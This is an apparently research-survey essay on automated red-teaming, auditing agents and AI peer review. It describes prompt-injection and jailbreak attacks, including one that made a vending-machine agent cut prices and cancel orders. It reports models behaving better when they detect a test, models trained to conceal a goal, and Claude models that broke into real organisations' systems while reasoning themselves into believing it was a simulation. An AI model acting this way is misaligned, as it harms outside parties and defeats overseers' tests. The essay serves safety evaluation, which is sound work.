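An attacker model rewarded only for success has little incentive to search for a second attack once it has a good one. Suppose the target writes a faulty median function whenever a request mentions speed or memory. An attacker that finds the speed failure can get the full reward by mentioning speed every time, and may never find the memory failure. Ten thousand such successes reveal only one flaw. Once developers fix it, the measured failure rate drops to almost nothing, even though requests that mention memory still fail.

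The penalty for drifting helps only up to a point. Under the objective above, the best possible attacker writes each question $x$ with a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\,e^{R(x)/\beta}$, where $R(x)$ is the average reward the question earns. If two questions were equally likely at the start and earn average rewards of 0.9 and 0.8, an attacker with $\beta = 0.02$ asks the first about 150 times as often as the second. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ratio is only 2.7, but the larger penalty also keeps the attacker close to the original model, which was not good at attacking.

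Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, found that no size of penalty they tried gave attacks that were both effective and varied. Their remedy was to pay the attacker for novelty. The reward became

$$R(y) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{wording}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)$$

alongside the usual penalty and a bonus for randomness. The first bonus shrinks as a question shares more short word sequences with earlier ones, and the second shrinks as its meaning gets closer to theirs. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much novelty is worth. Each repetition of an attack makes it less profitable, so the attacker has to move on. Randomness alone does not have this effect, because an attacker that picks at random from the same ten questions never finds an eleventh.

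The new attacker found more varied questions than earlier methods did, and against chatbots it also found more questions that worked. Published tests had found no toxic replies from a version of Llama 2 that Meta had trained to avoid them. Hong and colleagues found 196 prompts that produced toxic replies from it, using an attacker with only 137 million parameters.

However, the four examples in the paper's main text cast doubt on that number. All are polite, muddled replies. One says that becoming a doctor is not realistic for a language model, and the classifier gave it a 94% probability of being toxic. Another says that a Chinese cook has no personal life, which is arguably demeaning. At least some of the 196 successes therefore look like classifier mistakes.

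Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the problem in two. First, a language model produces a long list of different goals, each with its own yes-or-no question for a judge, such as whether the reply urges the user to exercise daily. Then the attacker trains to achieve the goals. It makes several attempts at each one, and after the first attempt its reward also depends on how much the new attack differs from the earlier ones:

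$$R = R_{\text{success}} \times R_{\text{difference}} \times R_{\text{length}}$$

Multiplying the parts of the reward keeps the attacker from neglecting any one of them, since a near-zero score for difference removes most of the reward for success. In one version, the researchers first removed the part of each attack's numerical representation that reflected its goal, so that only changes in style or tactics counted as differences. The length term discourages padding, which would make attacks look different without changing much.

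The next table shows results for attempts to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe text. Higher diversity scores mean that the attacks were less alike.

| Attacker | Success rate | Diversity | Diversity of style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting only | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reward for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Novelty bonus | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Separate goals, several attempts | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
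| The same, rewarded for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The success rates come from a moderation classifier that flags unsafe text of any kind. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether the attacks had achieved their assigned goals, the rate for both of the multi-attempt attackers was about 3%. The reward averaged the moderation score and the goal score, so an attacker could get half of the available success reward by triggering the classifier and ignoring the goal. The attackers mostly did this. Their attacks do vary, but much of that variety is in how they trigger one classifier.

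The method did better on indirect prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in something the target reads, such as a web page, to make it do something the user didn't ask for. No general classifier can recognise this, so attacks were judged only by whether they achieved their goal. The multi-attempt attacker succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 2% for prompting alone.

### Training attacker and defenders together

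In all this work, the target stayed the same while the attacker improved. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker trained through self-play against a group of defender models that were also learning. OpenAI built a large set of realistic scenarios for this training. Each specifies what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email, part of a file or the output of a tool, and what counts as a successful attack.

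GPT-Red earned a reward when it caused a valid failure. The defenders earned one when they resisted the attack and still completed the user's task. Without the task requirement, a defender could have earned its reward every time by refusing to do anything. Once the defenders learned to block an attack, it no longer earned GPT-Red a reward, so GPT-Red had to find another. Like a novelty bonus, this encouraged new attacks, but it discouraged only those that had stopped working.

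By the end, GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tried it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and kept GPT-Red private.

OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of a set of scenarios it had not trained on, while people succeeded in 13%. It also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the model trained on GPT-Red's attacks, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections.

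### Reading the GPT-Red results

The comparison with people used an internal copy of a public contest. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people in the contest made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if a program confirmed that the target had taken the harmful action and a judge model confirmed that the target's final reply did not reveal the attack.

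OpenAI does not say whether people attacked its copy or whether the 13% comes from the original contest. If it comes from the contest, it probably understates what people can do. GPT-5.1, with its reasoning mode off, joined only for the last wave and drew fewer attempts than the other models. Participants also chose which scenarios and models to attack, without knowing which model was which. Some scenarios may have gone unbroken on GPT-5.1 because few people tried them on that model.

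The number of attempts matters a great deal, because both figures are shares of scenarios and not of attempts. If each attempt has an independent chance $q$ of working, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts works is

$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 14 attempts would break 13% of scenarios and about 180 would break 84%. An attacker could therefore produce the whole gap by making 13 times as many attempts, with no more skill. OpenAI does not report how many attempts either side made. Persistence is an advantage of automated attackers, but the figures do not show that GPT-Red produces better attacks than people do.

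Other tests give clearer evidence of GPT-Red's ability. OpenAI set it against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in its office. After practising on a simulation, GPT-Red made the real agent cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Anyone with the machine's records can confirm these results. OpenAI also tested whether GPT-Red could steal data from a coding agent in ten new scenarios. It succeeded in more of them than GPT-5.5, which was simply prompted to attack.

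A different problem with the 0.05% success rate is that GPT-5.6 trained on attacks from the same attacker that then tested it. Suppose a model has 100 flaws and the attacker can exploit 60 of them. If training repairs exactly those 60, the attacker's success rate falls to zero, but 40 flaws remain. OpenAI measured the rate in scenarios held back from training, which shows that the defence works in new settings but not that it works against a new attacker.

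Some of OpenAI's other results are evidence of wider progress. On the company's hardest direct-injection benchmark, GPT-5.6 Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best model from four months earlier, and OpenAI found no loss of general ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals. But one older class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded over 95% of the time against GPT-5.1, and OpenAI says only that the rate is now below 10%, so it could still be far above 0.05%. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering this class, but people may have found it first. In the contest, a strategy with the same name and basic idea had the highest success rate of the 27 that Dziemian and colleagues identified.

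Even a 0.05% success rate matters for a model that reads a lot of untrusted text. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker has a 50% chance of succeeding at least once after about 1,400 attempts, and a 99% chance after 10,000.

An attacker that had no part in training GPT-5.6 would provide a fairer test. Gray Swan, the company behind the original contest, repeated it several times in 2026 and then helped launch a larger bug bounty, according to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

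The contest data also support training attackers against strong defenders. Dziemian and colleagues reran a sample of the successful attacks on every model. Those that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, worked on the others 44–81% of the time. None of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A second model checking an agent's work may therefore be fooled by the same hidden instruction as the agent, even if the two models come from different companies.

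### Agents that stage whole scenarios

A single message is a poor test of how a model behaves during a long task with files and tools. Auditing agents build such situations themselves. Anthropic released an open-source one called Petri in October 2025, and since Claude Sonnet 4.5 Anthropic has used it to assess every new Claude model. A test with Petri runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a short instruction, for example to see whether the target will hide a mistake from its user.
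2. An auditor model invents a setting, plays the user and makes up the output of any tools that the target calls.
3. If the conversation leads nowhere, the auditor can return to an earlier point and try something else.
4. A judge model scores the transcript against a fixed list of criteria, and people read the most worrying ones.

*Petri* (2025) describes the tool's first published trial, which ran 111 such instructions on 14 models. The trial drew out deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with misuse. Because the auditor tries to elicit these behaviours, the trial shows that they can occur, but not how often they would in ordinary use.

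An audit that finds nothing is hard to interpret unless we know how likely it was to find any flaws that were there. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) measured this for three agents by deliberately training flaws into models, the equivalent of planting errors in a batch of answers.

The first agent had to discover a goal that a model had been trained to conceal. It could talk to the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. A single run succeeded 13% of the time. Runs often failed because the agent fixed on an early idea and stopped considering others. Pooling the findings of many runs raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs had been independent, there would have been a 43% chance of at least one success in just four. Either the runs tended to go wrong in the same way, or the agent that combined their findings sometimes failed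 to recognise the right one.

The second agent designed tests for a behaviour researchers had named. In 88% of runs, its test correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it. The agent failed mostly on subtle or rare behaviours. The third agent received no hint about what to look for, held hundreds of conversations with each model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. People still had to read its transcripts to pick out the ones that mattered.

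These rates may not hold for natural flaws, for the same reason that planted errors can mislead. Anthropic also used the same hidden-goal problem to develop and test the first agent, which may have inflated the result.

A target model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 new scenarios and a check that flags unrealistic moves by the auditor. Signs that the target had detected the test fell by a median of 47.3% among Claude models.

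Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) measured realism by comparing audit transcripts with real ones and counting how often the audit looked more real. An audit indistinguishable from real use would look more real about half the time. Petri's audits did so 4.6% of the time, and 32.8% when the auditor could use real instructions, tool definitions and code from deployed systems. The rate at which targets cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This is mildly reassuring about the earlier audits, but even the improved ones were still easy to tell from real use, so a target that behaves well only in tests could have recognised them.

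In May 2026 Anthropic handed Petri to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*). Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* documentation lists more than 170 ready-made instructions. Independent ownership removes one conflict of interest, but a team that uses related models as auditor, target and judge still risks failures that all three miss.

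### Who decides that an attack worked

A judge's false alarms and false passes matter more in red-teaming than in ordinary review, because the attacker searches for whatever the judge rewards. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker can appear successful by finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used an attack toolkit called HackAgent to try to get three Claude models to comply with 7,826 harmful requests. A fast judge scored replies during each attack. Five models from different companies then re-examined every apparent success, which counted only if at least four confirmed it.

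The table shows the results of three kinds of attack on Claude Opus 4.8. The middle column is calculated from the study's counts and confirmation rates.

| Attack | Successes according to the first judge | Successes confirmed by the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a request after each refusal | 49% | 7.7% |
| Exploring a branching tree of rewrites | 16% | 8.5% |
| A single persuasive rewording | 5% | 3.0% |

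By the first judge's count, repeated rewriting was three times as effective as the tree search. By the panel's count, it was slightly less effective. (The two attacks did not cover exactly the same requests, so the comparison is rough.)

One likely reason is that repeated rewriting gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. It could try 12 versions in each of eight parallel conversations, and it stopped as soon as the judge reported a success. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its mistakes are independent, 96 tries have a 62% chance of producing at least one false alarm, compared with 1% for a single rewording.

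Re-judging removed many of these false alarms, but the result still depends heavily on how many judges must agree. The next table covers the tree search and the single rewording, which the study ran in full on all three models.

| Judges who must confirm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one | 10.4% | 4.5% | 9.9% |
| At least three | 8.7% | 3.5% | 9.4% |
| At least four | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |
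| All five | 1.4% | 0.8% | 4.1% |

Fable 5 does best under every rule, but the order of the other two depends on the rule. Fable 5.1 also faced a different attacker model, so part of its higher rate may reflect a better attacker. Rates drop sharply when all five judges must agree, largely because Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20% of the apparent successes while the other four confirmed 58–67%. An earlier version of the study used three judges, but one confirmed nearly everything, so its vote added almost nothing.

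The four more lenient judges agreed with one another on 81–89% of the replies, and judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, so four confirmations should not be counted as four independent opinions. Franco read a small sample of replies that all five judges had confirmed, and concluded that the judges were right even where the reply looked like a refusal. About a fifth of confirmed replies opened by declining or by taking an educational tone, but typically went on to supply the harmful content, so a person who checks only the first lines would overturn correct verdicts. Nobody has yet audited a large sample by hand.

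The panel reviewed only the replies that the first judge had flagged, so it could remove false alarms but could not catch replies that the first judge had wrongly passed. The share of flags that the panel upheld is therefore a poor measure of the first judge's quality. In the tree search against Fable 5.1, where the attacker model did its own scoring, the panel upheld 93.8% of the flags. The attacker model may have judged well, or it may have flagged only blatant cases and missed subtler ones.

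Checking a random sample of the replies that the judge passed would help to estimate how many failures it missed. Suppose the judge flags 500 of 10,000 replies, and a panel confirms that 300 of those are harmful. If 2% of the other 9,500 are also harmful, the judge has missed 190 failures, and the true total is 490. A random sample of 500 unflagged replies would contain about ten of them, enough to show that the reported figure of 300 is far too low.

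Programs avoid some of these mistakes, although they find only the failures they were written to detect. In the prompt-injection contest, the target's final reply often concealed its harmful actions, but a program checked the actions directly. Attackers made Gemini 2.5 Pro take the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and in roughly half of those its reply gave no sign of it. A judge that read only the replies would have missed these attacks.

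A search that finds no failures is also limited by what the judge can detect. If the judge finds no failures in 500,000 random questions, the rate of failures it can detect is probably below about 3 in 500,000 for questions of that kind. If it detects only half of all failures, the bound on the total rate doubles. If it never detects a certain kind of failure, the search gives no bound on that kind.

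Training an attacker can make it less likely to expose faults that the judge misses. Suppose the judge tests each median function only on lists with an odd number of items. A function that fails on even-length lists passes, the attacker gets no reward for the request that produced it, and training steers the attacker towards other requests. A person who reads a sample of the passed functions may overlook the fault too.

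## Observations of AI reviewers at work on research papers

Most experiments on shared errors use questions with an answer key. A research paper has no key, but several people usually review it separately, and some machine-learning conferences publish their reviews. Researchers can have models review the same papers and compare the criticisms.

At these conferences, each reviewer first reads the paper alone, lists its weaknesses and gives it a score. The authors reply in a rebuttal, the reviewers discuss the paper, and a senior researcher called the area chair decides whether to accept it.

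### One AI review for every paper

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) received nearly 29,000 papers for its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. It tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people, according to *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026). The organisers also added one clearly labelled AI review to the human reviews of each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review. This was the largest such deployment to date.

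*AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of authors, reviewers and committee members. Respondents broadly found the AI reviews useful and preferred them to human ones for technical accuracy and research suggestions. They also reported that the AI misread some equations and tables, struggled to separate important problems from trivial ones, and wrote too much. OpenAI, a sponsor of the conference, paid for the system's use of its models.

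Survey respondents can't report a fault that they and the AI both missed. Using one system on every paper also carries a risk that human reviewing largely avoids. If the system never checks whether a statistical test suits the data, it will skip that check on all 22,977 papers. Some human reviewers skip it too, but a paper usually has several reviewers, and another may catch the problem.

### Eight models on one panel

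Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested whether a committee could use several different models instead of one. They ran up to eight models from different families (Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek, Grok, Qwen, GLM and Kimi) on 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences from 2021 to 2025, and compared the results with what human reviewers and area chairs had written and decided at the time.

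Individual models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores about as closely as other human reviewers' scores did, and Kimi K3 did best. Even when pooled, the models' reviews left out 33–47% of the weaknesses that people had raised. Together, eight models scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, and their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as people's.

The formula for the error of an average shows how eight reviewers can be worth fewer than three. Let each reviewer's score have an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and let any two reviewers' errors have correlation $\rho$. The average of $k$ scores then has an error variance of

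$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{k}\right)$$

Adding reviewers reduces the independent part of their error but not the part they share. Suppose errors have a correlation of 0.12 between people and 0.36 between models, and one model is as accurate as one person, with error variance $\sigma^2$. Averaging eight models then leaves an error variance of $0.44\sigma^2$, the same as averaging 2.75 people. Even an unlimited number of models would leave $0.36\sigma^2$, more than four people would.

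### Rebuttal, discussion and decision

In the later stages of review, reviewers can correct one another. In Wei and colleagues' experiments, though, the models shifted in the same direction during the rebuttal, the discussion and the area chair's decision, and their shared errors persisted. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) also reports that after the models read each other's reviews, their ratings grew closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

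If four models score a paper 6, 7, 7 and 8 when it deserves a 4, and discussion then brings them all to 7, their average is still 3 points too high. The discussion removes only the differences that averaging would have cancelled anyway. It also makes the panel look more certain, which could mislead whoever makes the decision.

The researchers also had nine models act as area chairs. All nine went against the conference's actual decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they read the original human reviews. In one case, all nine recommended accepting a rejected paper after reading the AI reviews, but most agreed with the rejection after reading the human ones.

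Both rates are far higher than independent errors could produce. Even if each model contradicted the conference 40% of the time, nine independent models would all do so on only about 0.03% of submissions. But the comparison between 11.2% and 5.8% favours the human reviews, because a model that reads them sees arguments the conference used to make its decisions. And when all nine models disagree with the conference, the conference may be wrong.

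Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models, pointing out the weaknesses that the models had missed, and discouraging conformity. None restored independent judgement while also improving the panel's scores. The likely reasons differ from one remedy to another:

- More varied models still make many of the same errors, as the experiments on question sets found for accurate models from different companies.
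- Pointing out a missed weakness gives every model the same hint, so it can make their reviews more complete without making them more independent.
- Discouraging conformity can stop models from copying one another, but it can't remove an error that each of them made alone. It may also produce disagreement for its own sake. Adding a random number to every model's score would lower the correlation between their errors and make the average less accurate.

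A model may also mention a weakness and then give it almost no weight. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested this by changing five numbers in the text of each of 60 papers so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews of the altered papers quoted at least one of the wrong numbers, while about one in ten reviews of the original papers quoted such a number by coincidence. Yet the five errors together lowered the score by less than 3.5 points out of 100. Getting AI reviewers to mention more faults may therefore have little effect on their scores.

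### AI reviews that beat paid experts

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, reached a much more favourable conclusion. They used papers from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before journal submission. The collection contains 124 papers and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality.

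Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with instructions written for AI and web search, which it used 12.4 times per review on average. GPT-5.5, from a different company, then compared the AI and human reviews. To keep the comparison fair, it first read only the paper and decided which topics were relevant. Former journal editors also judged a sample of the review pairs without knowing which review was the AI's.

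The AI reviews did much better than the human reviews on every criterion. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of that in the human reviews.

King and Worthington tested several explanations less favorable to the AI. A model judge may prefer text that sounds like a model, so they rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style. Fluent reviews may score well even if they are generic, so they checked the claims in each review against the paper. They also tested whether Claude had an advantage from later work in its training data. Claude and GPT-5.5 may also share mistaken beliefs, which is harder to control for. The editors' verdicts are valuable because they don't depend on a second model.

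Earlier comparisons of human and AI reviewers conflict. King and Worthington cite one by Rajakumar and colleagues (2026) on 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, where human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. They also cite Zancanaro and colleagues (2026), who had two editors of a cardiology journal compare reviews of 40 manuscripts without knowing which were AI-written. The editors rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

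### Better reviews and less independent reviewers

King and Worthington asked which of two reviews is better, while Wei and colleagues asked how much a panel gains from each extra reviewer. A reviewer can do well in paired comparisons and still add little to a panel.

A hypothetical paper has 20 faults. Each human reviewer finds 6 of them, and the faults one person finds are independent of those another finds. One AI reviewer finds 10, but each additional AI reviewer finds mostly the same faults and adds only 1 new one.

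| Reviewers | Faults found |
|---|---|
| One person | 6 |
| One AI | 10 |
| Three AIs | 12 |
| Three people | About 13 |
| One AI and one person | 13 |

The AI beats the human reviewer in every one-on-one comparison, but three people together find slightly more faults than three AIs. One AI and one person together do about as well as three people, if the person is as likely to find the faults the AI missed as the ones it found.

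In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They rated an AI reviewer at 60.0% and the top human reviewer at 48.2%. But the overlap between AI reviewers was 21%, compared with 3% between human reviewers.

The two studies also differ in that King and Worthington tested advice, while much of Wei and colleagues' study concerns scores and decisions. The rapidPeer guidelines told King and Worthington's reviewers to help the author improve the paper and not to concentrate on whether it was good enough for a particular journal. King and Worthington also say that they did not measure the collective effect of journals switching to AI reviewing, and that is where correlated errors would matter most.

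*Position: Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* compares human and AI reviews of papers submitted to the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). The AI reviewers agreed too much, both about the same paper and across different papers. Agreement across papers suggests that some of their criticisms are stock complaints. Having a model rewrite a submission could also significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. If several models prefer the same style of writing, using more of them as reviewers will not correct for it.

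### Agreement with people is not accuracy

Wei and colleagues had to treat human judgements as the standard, although human reviewers make mistakes too. According to Newsroom America, their main measure of omissions gave the models no credit for concerns that only the models had raised. It also relied on automated assessments, which the researchers checked against human annotations.

If people raised 100 weaknesses and the models mentioned 60 of them, the models appear to have missed 40%. But if 20 of the human complaints were mistaken and the models rightly left them all out, the models mentioned 60 of 80 real weaknesses and missed only 25%. King and Worthington's finding that even good human reviews contained more incorrect claims makes this a serious possibility. The measure also doesn't count the real faults that the models found and people missed.

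Mistaken human scores can also inflate the correlation between the models' errors, as faulty answer keys can on benchmarks. They probably don't explain all of it, but measuring how much they do explain requires papers with independently confirmed faults.

### Planted errors in papers

Planted errors give a firmer standard. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, so the others found 22 of the 29 errors that the best one missed.

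Pooling did much better here than in Wei and colleagues' study. One possible reason is that the errors in Litvak's study are definite mistakes, while the weaknesses conference reviewers raise include matters of judgement, such as whether an idea is new enough. Another is that Litvak did not count false alarms, so a pool of reports got credit for every error it found and no penalty for false alarms.

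All seven errors that every system missed were omissions that Litvak had made by deleting information from the paper. Nothing on the page was wrong, so a reviewer had to think of what should have been there. The median function has the same kind of fault, because it has no code for even-length lists.

Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, tested two models with downloadable weights, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large. The August 2026 audit used 165 ICLR submissions that were too recent to be in either model's training data. Alharbi planted 145 errors in 55 of them and checked that each error was detectable. One error was a 2.5-fold speed-up in the abstract where the results gave 2.25.

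The models found 12.1% of the planted errors. When also told to cross-check numbers, figures and references, they found 22.2%. Alharbi measured only how many planted errors the reviews caught, so the added instruction may also have led to more false alarms.

With the ordinary prompt and no figures, Pixtral-Large caught 36% of contradictory numbers and Qwen caught 1%. Neither model ever noticed a reversed trend, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Using both models would therefore have helped catch contradictory numbers but not reversed trends.

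Half of the reviews written from the text alone made up descriptions of figures that the models had not received, although the instructions on the review form were to write "not assessable" in that case. A confident, specific comment about a figure is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer looked at it. When the models did receive the figures, they found fewer errors, gave higher scores, and never reliably checked a claim against the image.

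Human reviewers' average scores ranged from 3.4 out of 10 for clearly rejected papers to 6.8 for clearly accepted ones. The models' averages were between 7.0 and 8.1 for every group. Alharbi then had Qwen act as editor, reading each paper with its two reviews. Qwen agreed with the conference's decisions 60.6% of the time, the same rate as a rule that accepted any paper with an average score of at least 6.

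These models are much weaker than the best ones available in 2026, so their detection rates are a poor guide to current systems. (GPT-5 did better on the deliberately difficult errors of the FLAWS benchmark.) Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged whether reviews had found them, though a person who rechecked 63 of its judgements agreed with 92.1% of them.

Newer models can have the opposite fault and object to nearly everything. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, gave four current models 200 articles published that year in leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. The models recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of the 800 reviews. The rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%, and a model that objects to every article gives no information by objecting. When each article contained one planted flaw, the models found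 it between 17.0% and 60.5% of the time.

Publication does not prove that an article is sound, so some of those recommendations may have been right. Models give fewer false alarms when people ask them for definite mistakes instead of a verdict. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), experts confirmed 263 (83%) of 316 mistakes that an AI checker reported in 60 published papers on AI. Castillo-Ramirez (2026), in *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, describes using AI to check a few dozen published papers. The AI reported mistakes in five, including one of Castillo-Ramirez's own, and the mistakes in all five were real. Neither result shows how many mistakes the AI missed.

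### Counterexamples to theorems

Mathematics allows a stricter test, because a single counterexample refutes a general theorem. Anyone with enough training can check the counterexample without trusting the model that found it.

In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Gehrunger, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes using counterexamples on a large scale. Gehrunger and four colleagues worked with MathArena, a project that tests models on mathematics. They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems of papers on the preprint server arXiv and search for explicit counterexamples. They then had each counterexample verified and graded by severity, with these results:

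| Grade | Meaning | 656 papers, January 2025 – July 2026 | 137 papers, August – September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No counterexample found | 35.67% | 60.58% |
| Edge | The intent is clear, but the literal statement has a gap | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor | An error with a simple repair | 30.49% | 16.06% |
| Major | A central claim needs reworking | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The edge grade is necessary because a counterexample can refute a statement as written without refuting what its author meant. "Every positive whole number has a prime factor" is false for 1, but the author obviously meant numbers above 1. *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026), which tested models on randomly chosen conjectures, found counterexamples so simple that the models had probably misunderstood what the authors meant. One was the trivial group, which has only one element. Grading a counterexample therefore requires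 judging the author's intent as well as checking the calculation.

A paper may contain a serious mistake even if the model finds no counterexample. The model may have missed one, or the theorem may be true but its proof faulty, which a search for counterexamples to the theorem would not reveal.

### Why the share of major errors fell

Chance alone would rarely produce a fall from 5.95% (39 papers) to 1.46% (2 papers), but the size of the fall is very uncertain. With so few cases in the later group, the 95% confidence interval for its rate runs from about 0.2% to 5.2%. The rise in papers with no counterexample, from 36% to 61%, is much too large to be chance.

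Gehrunger thinks some authors probably ran an AI check before posting and fixed what it found. Over a quarter of arXiv papers in the later period acknowledged using AI. The essay also suggests that models may find it harder to spot errors in arguments that a model helped write.

Under both explanations, the number of errors found could fall faster than the actual number. For example, if 100 of 1,000 papers have a major error and a model can find 60 of those, the measured rate is 6%. If three quarters of authors first run a similar model and fix everything it finds, they repair 45 papers. The later search then finds only 15, so the measured rate drops by three quarters to 1.5%, about the same fall as in the study. The 40 errors that the model can't find also remain, so the true rate falls only from 10% to 5.5%.

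The two groups may also differ in other ways. Fields of mathematics vary in how easily a theorem can be tested on small examples, and the mix of fields may have changed. AI-assisted authors may state their theorems more carefully, which would remove edge cases without improving the mathematics. For older papers, the model may also have had access to corrections that were already published.

Errors can survive several AI checks. In one case from *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture, and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, reviewed it. OSVerify, a checking system that runs on leading models, then found a major error. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex found nothing wrong, but OSVerify found another error that broke the proof. Apart from OSVerify's checks, OpenAI's products did both the writing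 and the reviewing, which makes it more likely that writer and reviewer will miss the same errors.

OSVerify also found a significant mistake in each of eleven preprints in which OpenAI reported progress on central problems. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed. The main conclusions still held after revision, so a search for counterexamples to them would have found nothing. These cases include only OSVerify's successes, so they don't show how often errors survive checking. To find out whether errors have become rarer, specialists could check a random sample of papers from both periods without first seeing what any model had found.

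## Case reports of reviewers who accepted a model's account

A reviewer can check a theorem by looking for a counterexample, but when a model has worked alone for a day or talked with one person for weeks, the quickest thing to review is its own explanation of what it did. In two well-documented cases, reviewers relied on the model's explanation and later found it was wrong. One case involves researchers at Anthropic, and the other a man who used ChatGPT to check his own idea.

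### Anthropic's two readings of the same transcripts

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the transcripts of its cybersecurity tests, which record what a model wrote and did at every step. In these tests, a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden text. The instructions said the model was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it with access. In three incidents, Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations.

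Anthropic published its findings in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), a week after starting the search. Its reviewers read the reasoning that the models wrote as they worked. The models mostly described the real systems as part of the exercise, and the reviewers took this to be what the models believed. They concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a fault in the models' aims or judgement. They also noticed some warning signs. Early on, Claude Mythos 5 wrote that its plan would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, then argued itself back to the view that it was in a simulation.

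Six weeks later, Anthropic withdrew that reading in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), writing that it "should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed". After reviewing the models' actions and reasoning more thoroughly and testing the models' explanations in experiments, its researchers now saw two faults, which Anthropic calls biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

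### Judging each piece of evidence alone

The researchers showed each output that Mythos 5 had received from its software tools during the incident, by itself, to a separate instance of the same model and asked whether it was evidence of a real or a simulated system. The separate instances called 79% of the outputs signs of a real system. In its original reasoning, Mythos 5 had clearly done so only three times (1.1%). It had described 72% as part of the simulation and ignored the question for the other 27%.

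This comparison exaggerates the difference a little, because the separate instances had to answer a question that the original model could ignore. Even excluding the outputs it ignored, the original figure stays below 2%.

The original model's instructions also said that it was in a simulation, which the separate instances had not been told. Suppose this justifies odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and each realistic output is twice as likely to come from the real internet as from a simulation. If the outputs are independent evidence, each one halves the odds, so after seven the real internet is more likely, by 128 to 99. But someone who builds one realistic detail into a simulation has probably built in many, so a hundred such outputs may count for little more than one. Anthropic had made a similar point in July, noting that these tests often contain realistic details.

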